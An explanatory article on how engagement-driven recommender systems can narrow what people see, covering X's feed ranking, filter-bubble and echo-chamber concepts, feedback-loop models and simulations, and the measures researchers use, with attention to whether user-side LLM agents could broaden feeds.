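# Echo chambers in recommender systems and whether user-side LLM agents can reduce them

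## What are filter bubbles and echo chambers, and what does a recommender system do?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items, such as posts, videos or products, that a person sees on a website or app. Social networks, video services and online shops use recommender systems because they hold more items than anyone could look through. Elaine Rich wrote the first, Grundy, in 1979. It suggested books based on people's answers to questions about themselves. Most of today's systems choose items mainly from a record of what each person clicks, watches and buys.

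Many people fear that personalised selection confines people to the views and tastes they already hold. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what one person sees, caused by personalised selection. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views or tastes like their own, and the repetition reinforces them. Software, friendships and people's own choices can all create echo chambers. One proposed remedy is a second piece of software that works for the user and sits between them and the platform.

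### From candidates to feed

X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land reported, and released an update in May. The description supplied with the code (X, 2026) is a fair guide to how large recommenders generally work.

When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows, and the rest come from elsewhere on X. To find these, one part of a model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another part does the same for every post, and a search picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The remaining posts form the candidate list, which the system then ranks.

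For each candidate, a model then estimates how likely this person is to take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering over the post are among them, and so are muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns the fifteen probabilities into one score:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ × P(action₁₅)

The weights are positive for actions such as likes and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. For example, suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An argumentative political post with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list, so the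 political post ranks above the photo even though the person is less than half as likely to like it. Ordering items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, share or reply is called engagement-driven ranking.

X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a post gets the same score whether or not the nine posts above it make the same point. X does lower the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the list, but this adjustment doesn't apply when ten different authors express the same opinion.

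The person scrolls past some posts and likes others. The system records this behaviour and uses it for its next predictions, and engineers use such records to retrain the models. This creates a feedback loop between what people see and what they do.

Anyone who wants a different feed can therefore change the candidates or their order. Re-ranking changes only the order, so it can move a post from fortieth place to first but can't add a post that the system never retrieved.

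Collaborative filtering, the classic recommendation method, predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of other users with similar histories. Suppose Ana has watched a bread recipe, a chess lesson and a film about Everest. Ben has watched the same three videos and then a talk on beekeeping. The system recommends the beekeeping talk to Ana. It uses only the overlap between their histories, not any information about bread or bees. A real system does this with millions of users and gives more weight to the closer matches. If Ana had watched only the bread recipe, she would overlap with many people who have little else in common, and the prediction would be poor.

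A recommender system can sort people by politics even if nobody designed it to. If Ben's fourth video had been a campaign speech, the system would have recommended it to Ana. In *#Republic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) emphasizes that software with a record of someone's taste in music may be able to predict which films, books and even political candidates will appeal to them.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

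The idea of news tailored to one person is older than social media feeds, and it was hopeful at first. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, described it in his 1995 book *Being Digital*, in passages recorded in Elon University's database of predictions. He imagined an "interface agent" that would read every newspaper, follow every broadcast and write a summary for a single reader, a newspaper "in an edition of one". He called this The Daily Me, but thought that on a Sunday afternoon the same reader might prefer The Daily Us, with more serendipity and more things the reader "never knew" were interesting. Negroponte proposed a knob for turning personalization up or down and a slider for moving the slant of political stories from left to right.

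Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, treated the Daily Me as a warning. Citing services such as the TiVo television recorder and a website that let users assemble "a personal newscast", he argued that perfect filtering would remove two things a democracy needs: exposure to material people would not have chosen, and some experiences that most citizens share. He drew on a finding from social psychology called group polarization, in which like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after talking together. He explained that they hear mostly arguments for their own side, and that they shift towards the dominant position because they want the others to think well of them.

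In that early account, readers do most of the filtering themselves. By the time of Sunstein's *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), the vocabulary had grown to include "echo chambers" and "information cocoons". His Nieman Reports essay, *Enclave Extremism and Journalism's Brave New World*, describes the cocoons as "comfortable spaces in which people can reinforce their own convictions".

Eli Pariser, the activist who coined the term "filter bubble", attributed the cause to software rather than readers. After reading a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone, he compared results with a friend. They "were almost entirely different", he recalled in The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011). One comparison between two people proves little about search engines, but his definition lasted. He described the filter bubble as a "personal universe of information" that filters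 build for each person, and objected that what people tend to click on is not what they need to know. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book, Pariser gives three ways in which this differs from reading a partisan magazine: each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it.

The distinction between the two terms has since blurred. Sunstein's later work includes algorithms in his account of echo chambers, and *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covers 129 studies, found researchers using "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably. The review itself uses "echo chamber" for both. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this is a mistake. Following the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Frank Cappella, Nguyen reserves "echo chamber"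 for a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders. People who merely fail to hear other voices are in an "epistemic bubble", whether software or their own social life left those voices out. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but people who have learned to distrust the source may take the same material as proof that they were right. Research on recommenders mostly uses the looser sense of "echo chamber", which is the one defined at the start, but Nguyen's objection still applies to any remedy that works by showing people more.

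### Four conditions that can occur separately

Someone who complains of an echo chamber may mean narrow exposure, reinforcement among like-minded people, polarized attitudes, or narrow taste in shopping and entertainment. These often occur together but can occur separately.

Narrow exposure can be innocent. Nguyen imagines a person whose whole social network is intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears plenty about opera and ballet but could miss that the country was sliding into fascism. Nobody in the network needs to be pushing a political line, and the person may have no ill feeling towards outsiders and may buy and read all sorts of things. If a neighbour mentions the political situation, the person has no reason to dismiss it.

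Nguyen illustrates reinforcement with someone who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a circle of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they were chosen for agreeing, but it is easy to mistake for confirmation. Members of such a circle might still read widely, hear from sceptical dietitians every week and vote for different parties without hostility. Contact with the other side does not always weaken reinforcement. Ethan Zuckerman (2006) recalls a study by Eszter Hargittai of links between political blogs, in which many of the links across ideological lines were used to dismiss the other side.

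People can reinforce one another's views without a recommender system. In 2005 Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade gathered about 60 people from Colorado in groups of five or six, as Sunstein recounts in Nieman Reports. The groups from Boulder were liberal and those from Colorado Springs conservative, and the organisers screened out people who did not fit. The groups discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty. In almost every group, people held more extreme positions after the discussion than before it, and they disagreed less with one another, even in anonymous statements afterwards. In this case, reinforcement and polarized attitudes did occur together. But the organisers had selected for like-mindedness far more strictly than most feeds do, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it operates online.

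People can also hold polarized attitudes without any narrowing of their exposure. A common measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. For example, a voter might read a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper every morning and have friends in both parties, but rate their own party at 90 out of 100 for warmth and the other at 10, a gap of 80 points. This voter's exposure is broad, and it may even be part of the reason for the dislike.

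An online shop that learns that a reader wants only crime novels may never show them a history book or a poem, which is a real loss if the reader would have enjoyed one. This narrowing involves no political view or hostility to anyone. Recommending a wider range of books likewise does not address how customers feel about the other political party, so an experiment on book sales cannot settle a question about politics.

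Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in the political case in their survey, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*. They use "filter bubble" for what a person sees, "echo chamber" for who is connected to whom, and "polarization" for a property of a whole population.

### Software on the reader's side

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on very large amounts of text that can read instructions and item descriptions and reason about them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. An LLM agent is a program that gives an LLM a goal and tools, such as a search engine or a web browser, and lets it plan the steps, carry them out and adjust to what it finds. A user-side agent is software that acts on the user's instructions and stands between the user and the platform's recommendations. It might re-rank the platform's list, search beyond it, or replace it.

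An LLM agent acts for the user rather than the platform mainly because the user sets its goal. In X's ranking formula, X decides which actions count and how much. Users influence the result through their behavior, including muting and blocking. Pariser complained in The Marginalian that what people are willing to "Like" is a poor guide to what they would like to see, let alone what they need to see. An LLM can work from a plain request instead. Someone who always clicks on celebrity gossip late at night could write, "Put the council budget first, and once a day show me the best case against my own view." An engagement score would keep the gossip on top because the user is likely to click on it. The agent could put the budget first, provided it had access to a post about it.

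Negroponte had also drawn this contrast, in a passage that Elon University preserves. Advertisers guess what people want from demographic clusters, he wrote, whereas people could "tell a computer agent what we want, when we want it". In *My Problem with Agents*, an early attack on programs that get to know people and act on their behalf, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier feared that agents would do to the web what commercials had done to television. The company that makes a modern agent may also have business interests that differ from the user's.

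Negroponte's Daily Me, the made-to-order newspaper that alarmed Sunstein, was itself the work of a user-side agent. An agent that does what its user asks will broaden the view of a user who asks for breadth, but it may narrow the view of other users.

Whether a user-side LLM agent can reduce echo chambers depends first on how much narrowing recommender systems cause, compared with friends and free choice, because an agent can only undo the platform's selection or add what it left out. It also depends on whether re-ranking the platform's list is enough or the agent has to look beyond it, and on whether a broader feed has any effect on the people who read it. Some users may gain while others lose good recommendations. An agent that learns its user's preferences well enough might also narrow that person's view further than the platform did.

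## How can engagement-driven recommendation narrow what a person sees?

A recommender that ranks by predicted engagement treats a person's clicks as a record of their taste and uses them to build the next list. But the person can only click on items the recommender selected, so the record contains plenty of evidence about the items shown most often and none about most of what the person might have liked.

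### A small preference, repeated

Suppose a feed covers only two topics, A and B, and the person is close to indifferent between them. They click on 55% of the A items they see and 45% of the B items. If A fills a share p of the list, its share of the clicks is

p′ = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.45(1 − p))

and the system gives A that share of the next list. With 50 items on each topic, the person makes 27.5 clicks on A and 22.5 on B, so A gets 55% of the next list. That list produces 30.25 clicks on A and 20.25 on B, and A's share rises to 60%. It reaches 73% after five rounds and about 88% after ten, although the person's taste hasn't changed at all. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 55/45 each time, and nothing in the formula stops it. A weaker preference only takes longer. Someone who clicks on 51% of A items and 49% of B items gets to the same 88% in about fifty rounds.

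Part of the problem is that this system counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. The click rates stay at 55% and 45% in every round, so a system that tracked the rates could hold A at 55% of the list. But engagement-driven ranking sorts items by their chance of a click, so if it had the exact rates and no other information about the items, it would put A in every slot.

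Filling some slots at random limits the narrowing. If the system fills 10% of the list evenly at random, A's share of the list becomes 0.9p′ + 0.05, where p′ is the share that clicks alone would produce. A's share reaches 75% after ten rounds and settles near 79%, where the random slots offset the rise to 82% that clicks alone would cause.

The example leaves out other users, the thousands of topics in a real feed and the constant arrival of new items. It also ignores that people search, follow friends' links and close the app. The most important omission is probably boredom. If the person tires of A, and its click rate has dropped to 45% by the time it fills 70% of the list, the two rates are equal and A's share stops growing. The numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how fast any real feed would narrow.

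*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) reports the same pattern in a fuller simulation of news reading. Simulated readers read increasingly extreme news even when the researchers held the readers' political preferences constant. When recommendations could change those preferences too, the readers moved towards more extreme positions. A "calibrated" recommender, which tries to match the mix of items to the user's past interests, slowed the process but did not prevent it.

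### What happens if tastes change too?

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied mathematically what happens when exposure alters a person's interests. They give each item a number for the person's interest in it, positive for liking and negative for dislike. They call the person's interests degenerate if these numbers move arbitrarily far from where they started. Writing μₜ for the full set of interests at step t, the strong version of this condition is

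‖μₜ − μ₀‖ → ∞ as t → ∞, with probability 1.

In the weak version, the distance eventually exceeds any limit one cares to name, but it may shrink again afterwards.

The theorems concern an item that the system keeps showing forever. Weak degeneracy follows if a technical continuity condition holds and there is some level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising interest, and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. Strong degeneracy requires two more conditions. No single showing can change interest by more than a fixed amount, and at the extremes the average change must push interest further outwards by at least some fixed amount. Interest is then certain to go to plus or minus infinity.

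Jiang and colleagues describe these conditions as mild. They are mild mathematically, but the strong version requires people who are already very interested in something to become more interested, on average, every time they see it, which isn't true of anyone who gets bored. The theorems also describe what happens after unlimited showings, so they don't establish how long the effect would take.

The recommender matters in this model because it controls how often each item appears. In a simulation with 100 items, five of them shown at each of 5,000 steps, every recommender except one that chose at random quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with clicks. Interests drifted even under random choice, but much more slowly. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them by trial and error. Adding a little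 noise to the perfect recommender sped up the drift, because random picks sometimes turned up items whose appeal to the user grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed it. The best remedies that Jiang and colleagues found were continued random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep appearing forever.

This analysis covers a single user and treats items as unrelated, so a click on one chess video reveals nothing about the user's interest in another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this "violates the essence of how collaborative filtering works". In their model, a list of numbers u describes the user and a list x describes each item. The item's score is s = u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The system converts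 the score into a predicted chance of a like, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of zero means 50%. It then picks items at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(βs). As β increases, the system favors the top-scoring items more, until it picks almost nothing else.

The result depends on an assumption that Kalimeris and his co-authors call drift, which is that a person likes an item slightly more than the system predicts if the item's score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative. Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance that someone will like a chess video and the true chance is 62%. Feedback leads the system to raise its estimate to 62%, but under the drift assumption the true chance is then slightly higher again, so the estimate never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary along every feature, the only resting point is u = 0, a person with no preferences.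 From any other point, each expected update strengthens the preferences the system attributes to the person.

This result depends mostly on the drift assumption. The model defines a person's taste relative to the system's estimate, so taste always stays one step ahead of the estimate. This definition excludes someone whose chance of liking chess videos stays at 62%. The result still shows how little drift the feedback loop needs. In simulations, a user who started with some affinity for a rare kind of content saw it more and more often, even when it made up only 0.1% of the items. Recommendations reached it through more ordinary items that resembled it.

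The same team ran an experiment on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. For each user, videos with borderline nudity had averaged over 25% of what they saw for a week. Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for the treatment group. Over three weeks, these users saw fewer of them, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021) presents this as a benefit to both users and the platform. The experiment tested a remedy but not the theorem, because the paper reports what people saw and how much they interacted, not whether their tastes had drifted.

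### When people become more alike

Recommendations can also narrow what a whole population consumes while everyone's tastes stay fixed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user chose one item per step, based on its apparent value and its position in the list. On average, users already knew 98% of an item's value to them, so they relied little on the recommender to judge it. The study compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an "ideal" recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

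Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. If Ana and Ben have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is harmless, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so they looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

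When researchers trained each system once, overlap between similar users rose slightly and then fell back to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step on behaviour shaped by its own recommendations, every method except random recommendation pushed overlap above the ideal level, and users got no extra value. The researchers attribute this to algorithmic confounding, in which the system treats a click as a sign of taste even though the item's position in the list may have caused it. Users who got less value generally had more excess overlap with the user most similar to them. Even users paired at random became more alike, most of all when the system recommended popular items.

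Here, people's choices converge and individuals lose the items that suited only them, whereas Pariser pictured each person alone in a private universe. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the "tyranny of the majority" and niche echo chambers may have the same cause, a system that relies too heavily on a rough model of its users.

### Popular items and active users

Popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to favour items that are already widely consumed, is one way this convergence happens. A popular film appears in many people's histories, so collaborative filtering finds many reasons to recommend it. Some of those people watch it, which adds to the evidence in its favour. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, express this as a formula. If a site holds D ratings, users accept K recommendations, and the recommended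 items are more popular than the items already rated by an average of θ, then the average popularity in the data rises by

Kθ / (D + K).

A hypothetical film site has 100,000 ratings. Averaged across those ratings, the film being rated has 200 raters. The recommended films average 250 raters. If users accept 10,000 recommendations and rate each film, the site's average rises by 10,000 × 50 / 110,000, or about 4.5 raters. The next recommendations start from this higher average.

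Mansoury and colleagues then ran the loop for 20 rounds on MovieLens, a public set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They tested two forms of collaborative filtering and a recommender that listed the most popular films. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the system recommended fewer different films overall. However, the simulated users' chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, so they couldn't reject popular films out of dislike for them. The researchers point out that the loop changed the system's record of people's tastes, not the tastes themselves.

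Popularity bias also has no agreed definition. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) notes that researchers often use the same measures for related but distinct ideas, such as fairness to items, diversity and novelty. A list full of popular items may suit someone who prefers them.

A shared model can also favour the tastes of people who use the service most. Suppose 20 users have made 500 clicks each and 80 have made 25 each. The 20 active users supply 10,000 of the 12,000 clicks, or 83%, so a model trained to predict clicks accurately on average mostly learns to predict theirs. It has little data on each less active user, so the system relies on patterns from other people instead. Because more activity produces more data, the model can keep improving for the people it already serves well.

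The MovieLens simulation provides some indirect evidence that active users outweigh less active ones. Men made up 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings, with the average man rating 174 films and the average woman 144. Over the 20 rounds, women's recorded tastes changed more than men's and moved towards those of the original population, which male users dominated. This mostly shows the effect of men's larger numbers, and only partly that of their greater activity. Mansoury and colleagues suggest grouping people by number of ratings in future work.

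An individual has limited power over a model built from everyone's data. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) also simulated recommendations to MovieLens users and found that long exposure substantially reduced the variety of films they received. By then, it was difficult for a user to escape the echo chamber by changing only their own ratings. A user-side agent that tried to broaden a feed by clicking on different items might face the same difficulty.

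### The person's own choices and social ties

People also narrow their own feeds. They follow friends and commentators they agree with, skip articles that annoy them and search for what they already believe. An engagement-driven recommender can learn and repeat these habits, which makes it hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the person and how much from the software. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) adds that people tend to behave like the majority, so the data overstate agreement even before any model has used them.

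A person's choices can also work against the loop. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, examines two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. The researchers argue that most people don't find such content useful and decline it when it appears, so a system that learns from their behaviour can then show it less. An automated account that accepts everything gives the system no such feedback, and neither do the compliant users in many simulations.

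People influence their friends and drop friends who disagree with them, so a social circle can become more uniform even without a recommender. A platform may speed this up by trying to keep interactions pleasant. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) describes earlier modelling work in which reducing disagreement between connected people significantly increased polarization.

### Simulations published in 2026

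Simulations let researchers rerun the same period with different recommenders under identical conditions, which they can't do on a real platform. Researchers can also use them to test whether a mechanism is enough to produce narrowing, but simulations cannot show that the mechanism operates in people, or how strongly. A feedback loop forms both in Chaney's model, where users' tastes never change, and in Kalimeris's, where they always do, so researchers couldn't tell from a narrow feed on a real platform which model was right.

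Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, asked how the type of recommendation affects the order of events. They simulated 500 agents, each following about 15 others and holding an opinion between −1 and 1. At each step, an agent saw posts from the accounts it followed, plus up to ten recommended posts. It shifted its opinion towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it and ignored the rest. For example, an agent at 0.2 would move slightly towards a post at 0.5 but ignore one at −0.6. An agent might also unfollow an account whose post it rejected and follow one whose recommended post it agreed with.

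The researchers compared "link-based" recommendations, from accounts that share many connections with the agent, with "content-based" recommendations of the posts closest to the agent's opinion. They tested 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. When agents were about as ready to change their minds as to change whom they followed, content-based recommendation tended to make them sort themselves into like-minded clusters before opinions across the population had split into camps. In these runs, it also made unfollowing happen earlier, by 32% on the researchers' time scale.

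When agents could not repost, runs that segregated first almost always ended in consensus. Allowing reposts left a significant proportion of these runs in separate camps and raised the number of changes in whom agents followed by 34%. This is partly because a like-minded account can repost something its follower rejects, which gives the follower a reason to unfollow it.

Content-based recommendation was not harmful in every case. When influence was much stronger than the tendency to unfollow, content-based recommendation sometimes had the opposite effect and made opinions split first. In runs that ended in consensus, it tended to steer the population away from high polarization along the way. The outcomes also depend on a rule that distant opinions don't affect an agent's own. A real person might find an opposing post persuasive, or so irritating that they move further away from it.

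In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced such rules with a language model and studied a newer kind of system, the generative recommender. A traditional recommender scores the items in a catalogue and picks the best, whereas a generative one writes out the short code assigned to the item it recommends, one part at a time. The first part of the code stands for a broad group of items, and later parts stand for finer distinctions.

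The researchers simulated shoppers using the purchase histories of 4,905 Amazon customers who bought office products and 19,412 who bought toys. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered every shopper five products, and an LLM, Qwen3-8B, picked one based on the shopper's profile and recent choices. The researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices. They used the Jaccard index to track how much different shoppers' lists overlapped, and the Gini coefficient to track how concentrated the recommendations were. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every product appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few products fill nearly all the slots.

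| Recommender | Type | Overlap after 15 cycles, office products | Overlap after 15 cycles, toys | Concentration, toys (first → last cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results for office products support this, since shoppers' lists stayed more distinct, and so do most of their results on the variety of product categories each shopper saw. For toys, however, OneRec ended with the highest overlap between shoppers' lists of the four systems, and both generative systems concentrated on fewer toys than either traditional system, at the start and at the end. All four became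 more concentrated over time.

The generative systems also concentrated their recommendations in fewer broad groups of items, each identified by a first code. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. TIGER still made varied choices within those groups but had largely stopped using the others. Larger models narrowed less. On toys, the largest version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible first codes at the end, compared with 63 for the smallest.

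The simulated shoppers had to choose one of the five products every time, with no option to buy nothing, search for something else or go to another shop. Yang and colleagues ran each setup only once and did not check the LLM's choices against those of real customers. They warn against treating the numbers as estimates of how severe the problem is in reality. The comparison between recommenders is more informative than the size of any one effect, but with only one run per setup, the differences between recommenders could also be due to chance.

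Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, put 12 LLM agents with different personas into a small social network for six rounds. The agents wrote short posts about platform policy questions, such as whether to label AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts. In one condition, each agent saw only the topic. In another, it also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. These two conditions made up half of the study's 448 trials, and the rest tested attempts at manipulation.

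Agents with the ranked feed wrote more similar posts. Similarity in vocabulary, scored from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same mix of words), rose by 0.008 in four smaller models and 0.011 in three larger ones. The effect is small but consistent, appearing in six of the seven models and, on average, in all four topics. The score measures only wording, and agents can use the same words to disagree. Each trial was also set up to favour one side, and in the smaller models the ranked feed reduced the share of agents who kept to the other side by 3.9 percentage points. The result for the larger models was inconclusive.

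The experiment can't show that ranking by likes caused the convergence, because agents in the comparison group saw no posts from other agents. Reading the same five posts in random order might have had the same effect. Usman and Williamson propose adding an unranked feed to test this, and they don't claim that people would respond as their agents did.

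## How are filter bubbles and echo chambers measured?

Researchers look for filter bubbles and echo chambers in the lists people receive, in the ties between people and in survey answers, and their findings often depend on which of these they examine. Among the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, those based on homophily, the tendency to connect with people like oneself, often found echo chambers, as did many computational analyses of social media data. Studies of what people encounter across all their media, including surveys, tended not to find them. Both groups may be right, since someone can have like-minded friends on one site and still hear opposing arguments on the evening news.

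### One person's list

Topic entropy measures how evenly a list covers different topics:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the list on topic k, and the sum runs over all topics. Entropy is zero if every item is on the same topic. If ten items are spread evenly over five topics, each topic has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is 2.32 bits. If eight items are about football, one is about cooking and one is about tax, the entropy is 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 1.61 and 0.64 for these two lists. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that divides entropy by its maximum, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

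Entropy depends on how the articles are labelled. If they are labelled by topic, ten articles split evenly across five political issues have an entropy of 2.32 bits, even if all ten argue for the same party. Entropy also treats all topics as equally different, so football is as far from rugby as it is from tax.

Average dissimilarity can allow for such differences. Researchers choose a distance d between any two items and average it over every pair in a list of n items:

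average dissimilarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

*Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024) measures the distance between two items as one minus the Jaccard index of their genres. A romantic comedy and a crime comedy have three genres between them and share one, so their distance is 2/3. A simpler measure sets the distance to 0 for items on the same topic and 1 for items on different topics. By this measure, the evenly spread list above scores 40/45, or 0.89, because 40 of its 45 pairs contain items on different topics. The football-heavy list scores 17/45, or 0.38.

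Neither measure accounts for the order of items. A reader who stops after three items sees only football if the eight football items come first, but the list gets the same score wherever they appear. Participants in a study described in *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, noticed differences in variety between lists. But *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) warns that perceived diversity often doesn't match measured diversity, and cites work suggesting that researchers should validate their measure for each application.

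Measuring filter bubbles and echo chambers in news takes more than topic labels, so *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for testing news recommenders, includes five measures that can use an article's sentiment, the people and political parties it mentions, and the reader's history.

### Many people's lists

While the Jaccard index compares two people's lists, catalogue coverage measures how much of the stock reaches anyone at all:

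coverage = different items recommended to at least one user / items available

A news site might have 1,000 articles and 100 readers, each of whom sees ten. If everyone gets the same ten articles, spread evenly over five topics, each reader's entropy is 2.32 bits but coverage is only 1%. If each reader gets ten articles on a single topic, and nobody else sees those articles, coverage is 100% and overlap is zero, but each reader's entropy is also zero. The first case resembles the convergence in Chaney's simulations, and the second resembles Pariser's private universe. Someone who used only one of these measures would miss one of the two problems.

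The measures also diverged in the simulation by Yang and colleagues. For toys, the generative recommender OneRec gave the average shopper a wider spread of fine-grained categories over time, with entropy rising to about 1.5 times its first-cycle level. Over the same period, the overlap between shoppers' lists grew by about a fifth.

A system can easily raise its coverage by recommending random items, whether or not anyone wants them. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) proposes counting only items that the system recommended and at least one user clicked. The study of LLM re-ranking applies the same idea to dissimilarity, which it also calculates for only the relevant items in a list.

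### Ties and exposures

For social networks, a simple measure is the E-I index, which compares a person's external ties, E, to people on the other side with their internal ties, I, to people on their own:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

Someone who follows 30 like-minded accounts and 10 opposing ones scores (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5, on a scale from −1 (only like-minded ties) to +1 (only opposing ties). But if three quarters of the accounts on the site share this person's politics, following 40 at random would produce the same score on average. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this by subtracting the like-minded ties expected by chance, so that random mixing scores about zero.

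The cross-cutting exposure ratio is the share of posts a person sees that come from the other side. It can differ from the share of accounts they follow on that side, because the platform may show them almost nothing from those accounts. For example, if 4 of the 80 posts a person sees come from the other side, the ratio is 5%, even if 25% of the accounts they follow are on that side.

Other scores describe a whole network. To calculate the random-walk controversy score, researchers first use software to divide the network into two sides, X and Y. They then start at an account and repeatedly follow a link at random. If P(X→Y) is the chance that a walk starting in X ends in Y, the score is

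RWC = P(X→X) × P(Y→Y) − P(X→Y) × P(Y→X)

If 90% of walks end on the side where they started, the score is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80. If half the walks cross to the other side, the score is zero.

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested this score and seven others on random networks, and none reliably came out at zero. The software that divides a network looks for two separate groups, and it can find them even among random links. Conversations about a 2015 British election debate scored 0.57, and the network still averaged 0.27 after the researchers shuffled its links, preserving only the number each account had. A Finnish network about a law on transgender rights scored higher, at 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. Adjusting the scores for the shuffled results made them 38% to 220% better at identifying polarized networks in a set of 203.

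For news, researchers often use a segregation index. The index is the average conservative share of the audience at the outlets conservatives visit, minus the same average for the outlets liberals visit. It is 0 if everyone visits the same outlet and 1 if conservatives and liberals never visit the same outlet.

The result can depend on what researchers count as an outlet. If conservatives all watch one YouTube video and liberals all watch another, the index is 0 when each website counts as an outlet and 1 when each video does. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, an essay by a former Facebook researcher, argues that counting by website has led many studies to understate segregation.

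### What people say

Researchers use surveys to measure people's attitudes, which none of these measures covers. Affective polarization is calculated from warmth ratings that people give in survey questions called "feeling thermometers". Surveys can also ask about particular policies or about the posts themselves. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how individual political tweets made them feel about the other side. This measures an immediate reaction, which may fade within hours.

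Whether a study finds a political effect can depend on which survey questions it asks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people to X's algorithmic feed had no significant effect on affective polarization but shifted some of their opinions on policy and current events. If the study had used only feeling thermometers, it would have found no significant political effect.

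Some surveys also mix exposure with attitudes in a single measure. The former Facebook researcher's essay discusses an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became less polarized on an index that included how much news they saw from their own side. Without that item, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the essay, most political scientists would treat exposure to such news as a possible cause of polarization, not a part of it.

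### Compared with what?

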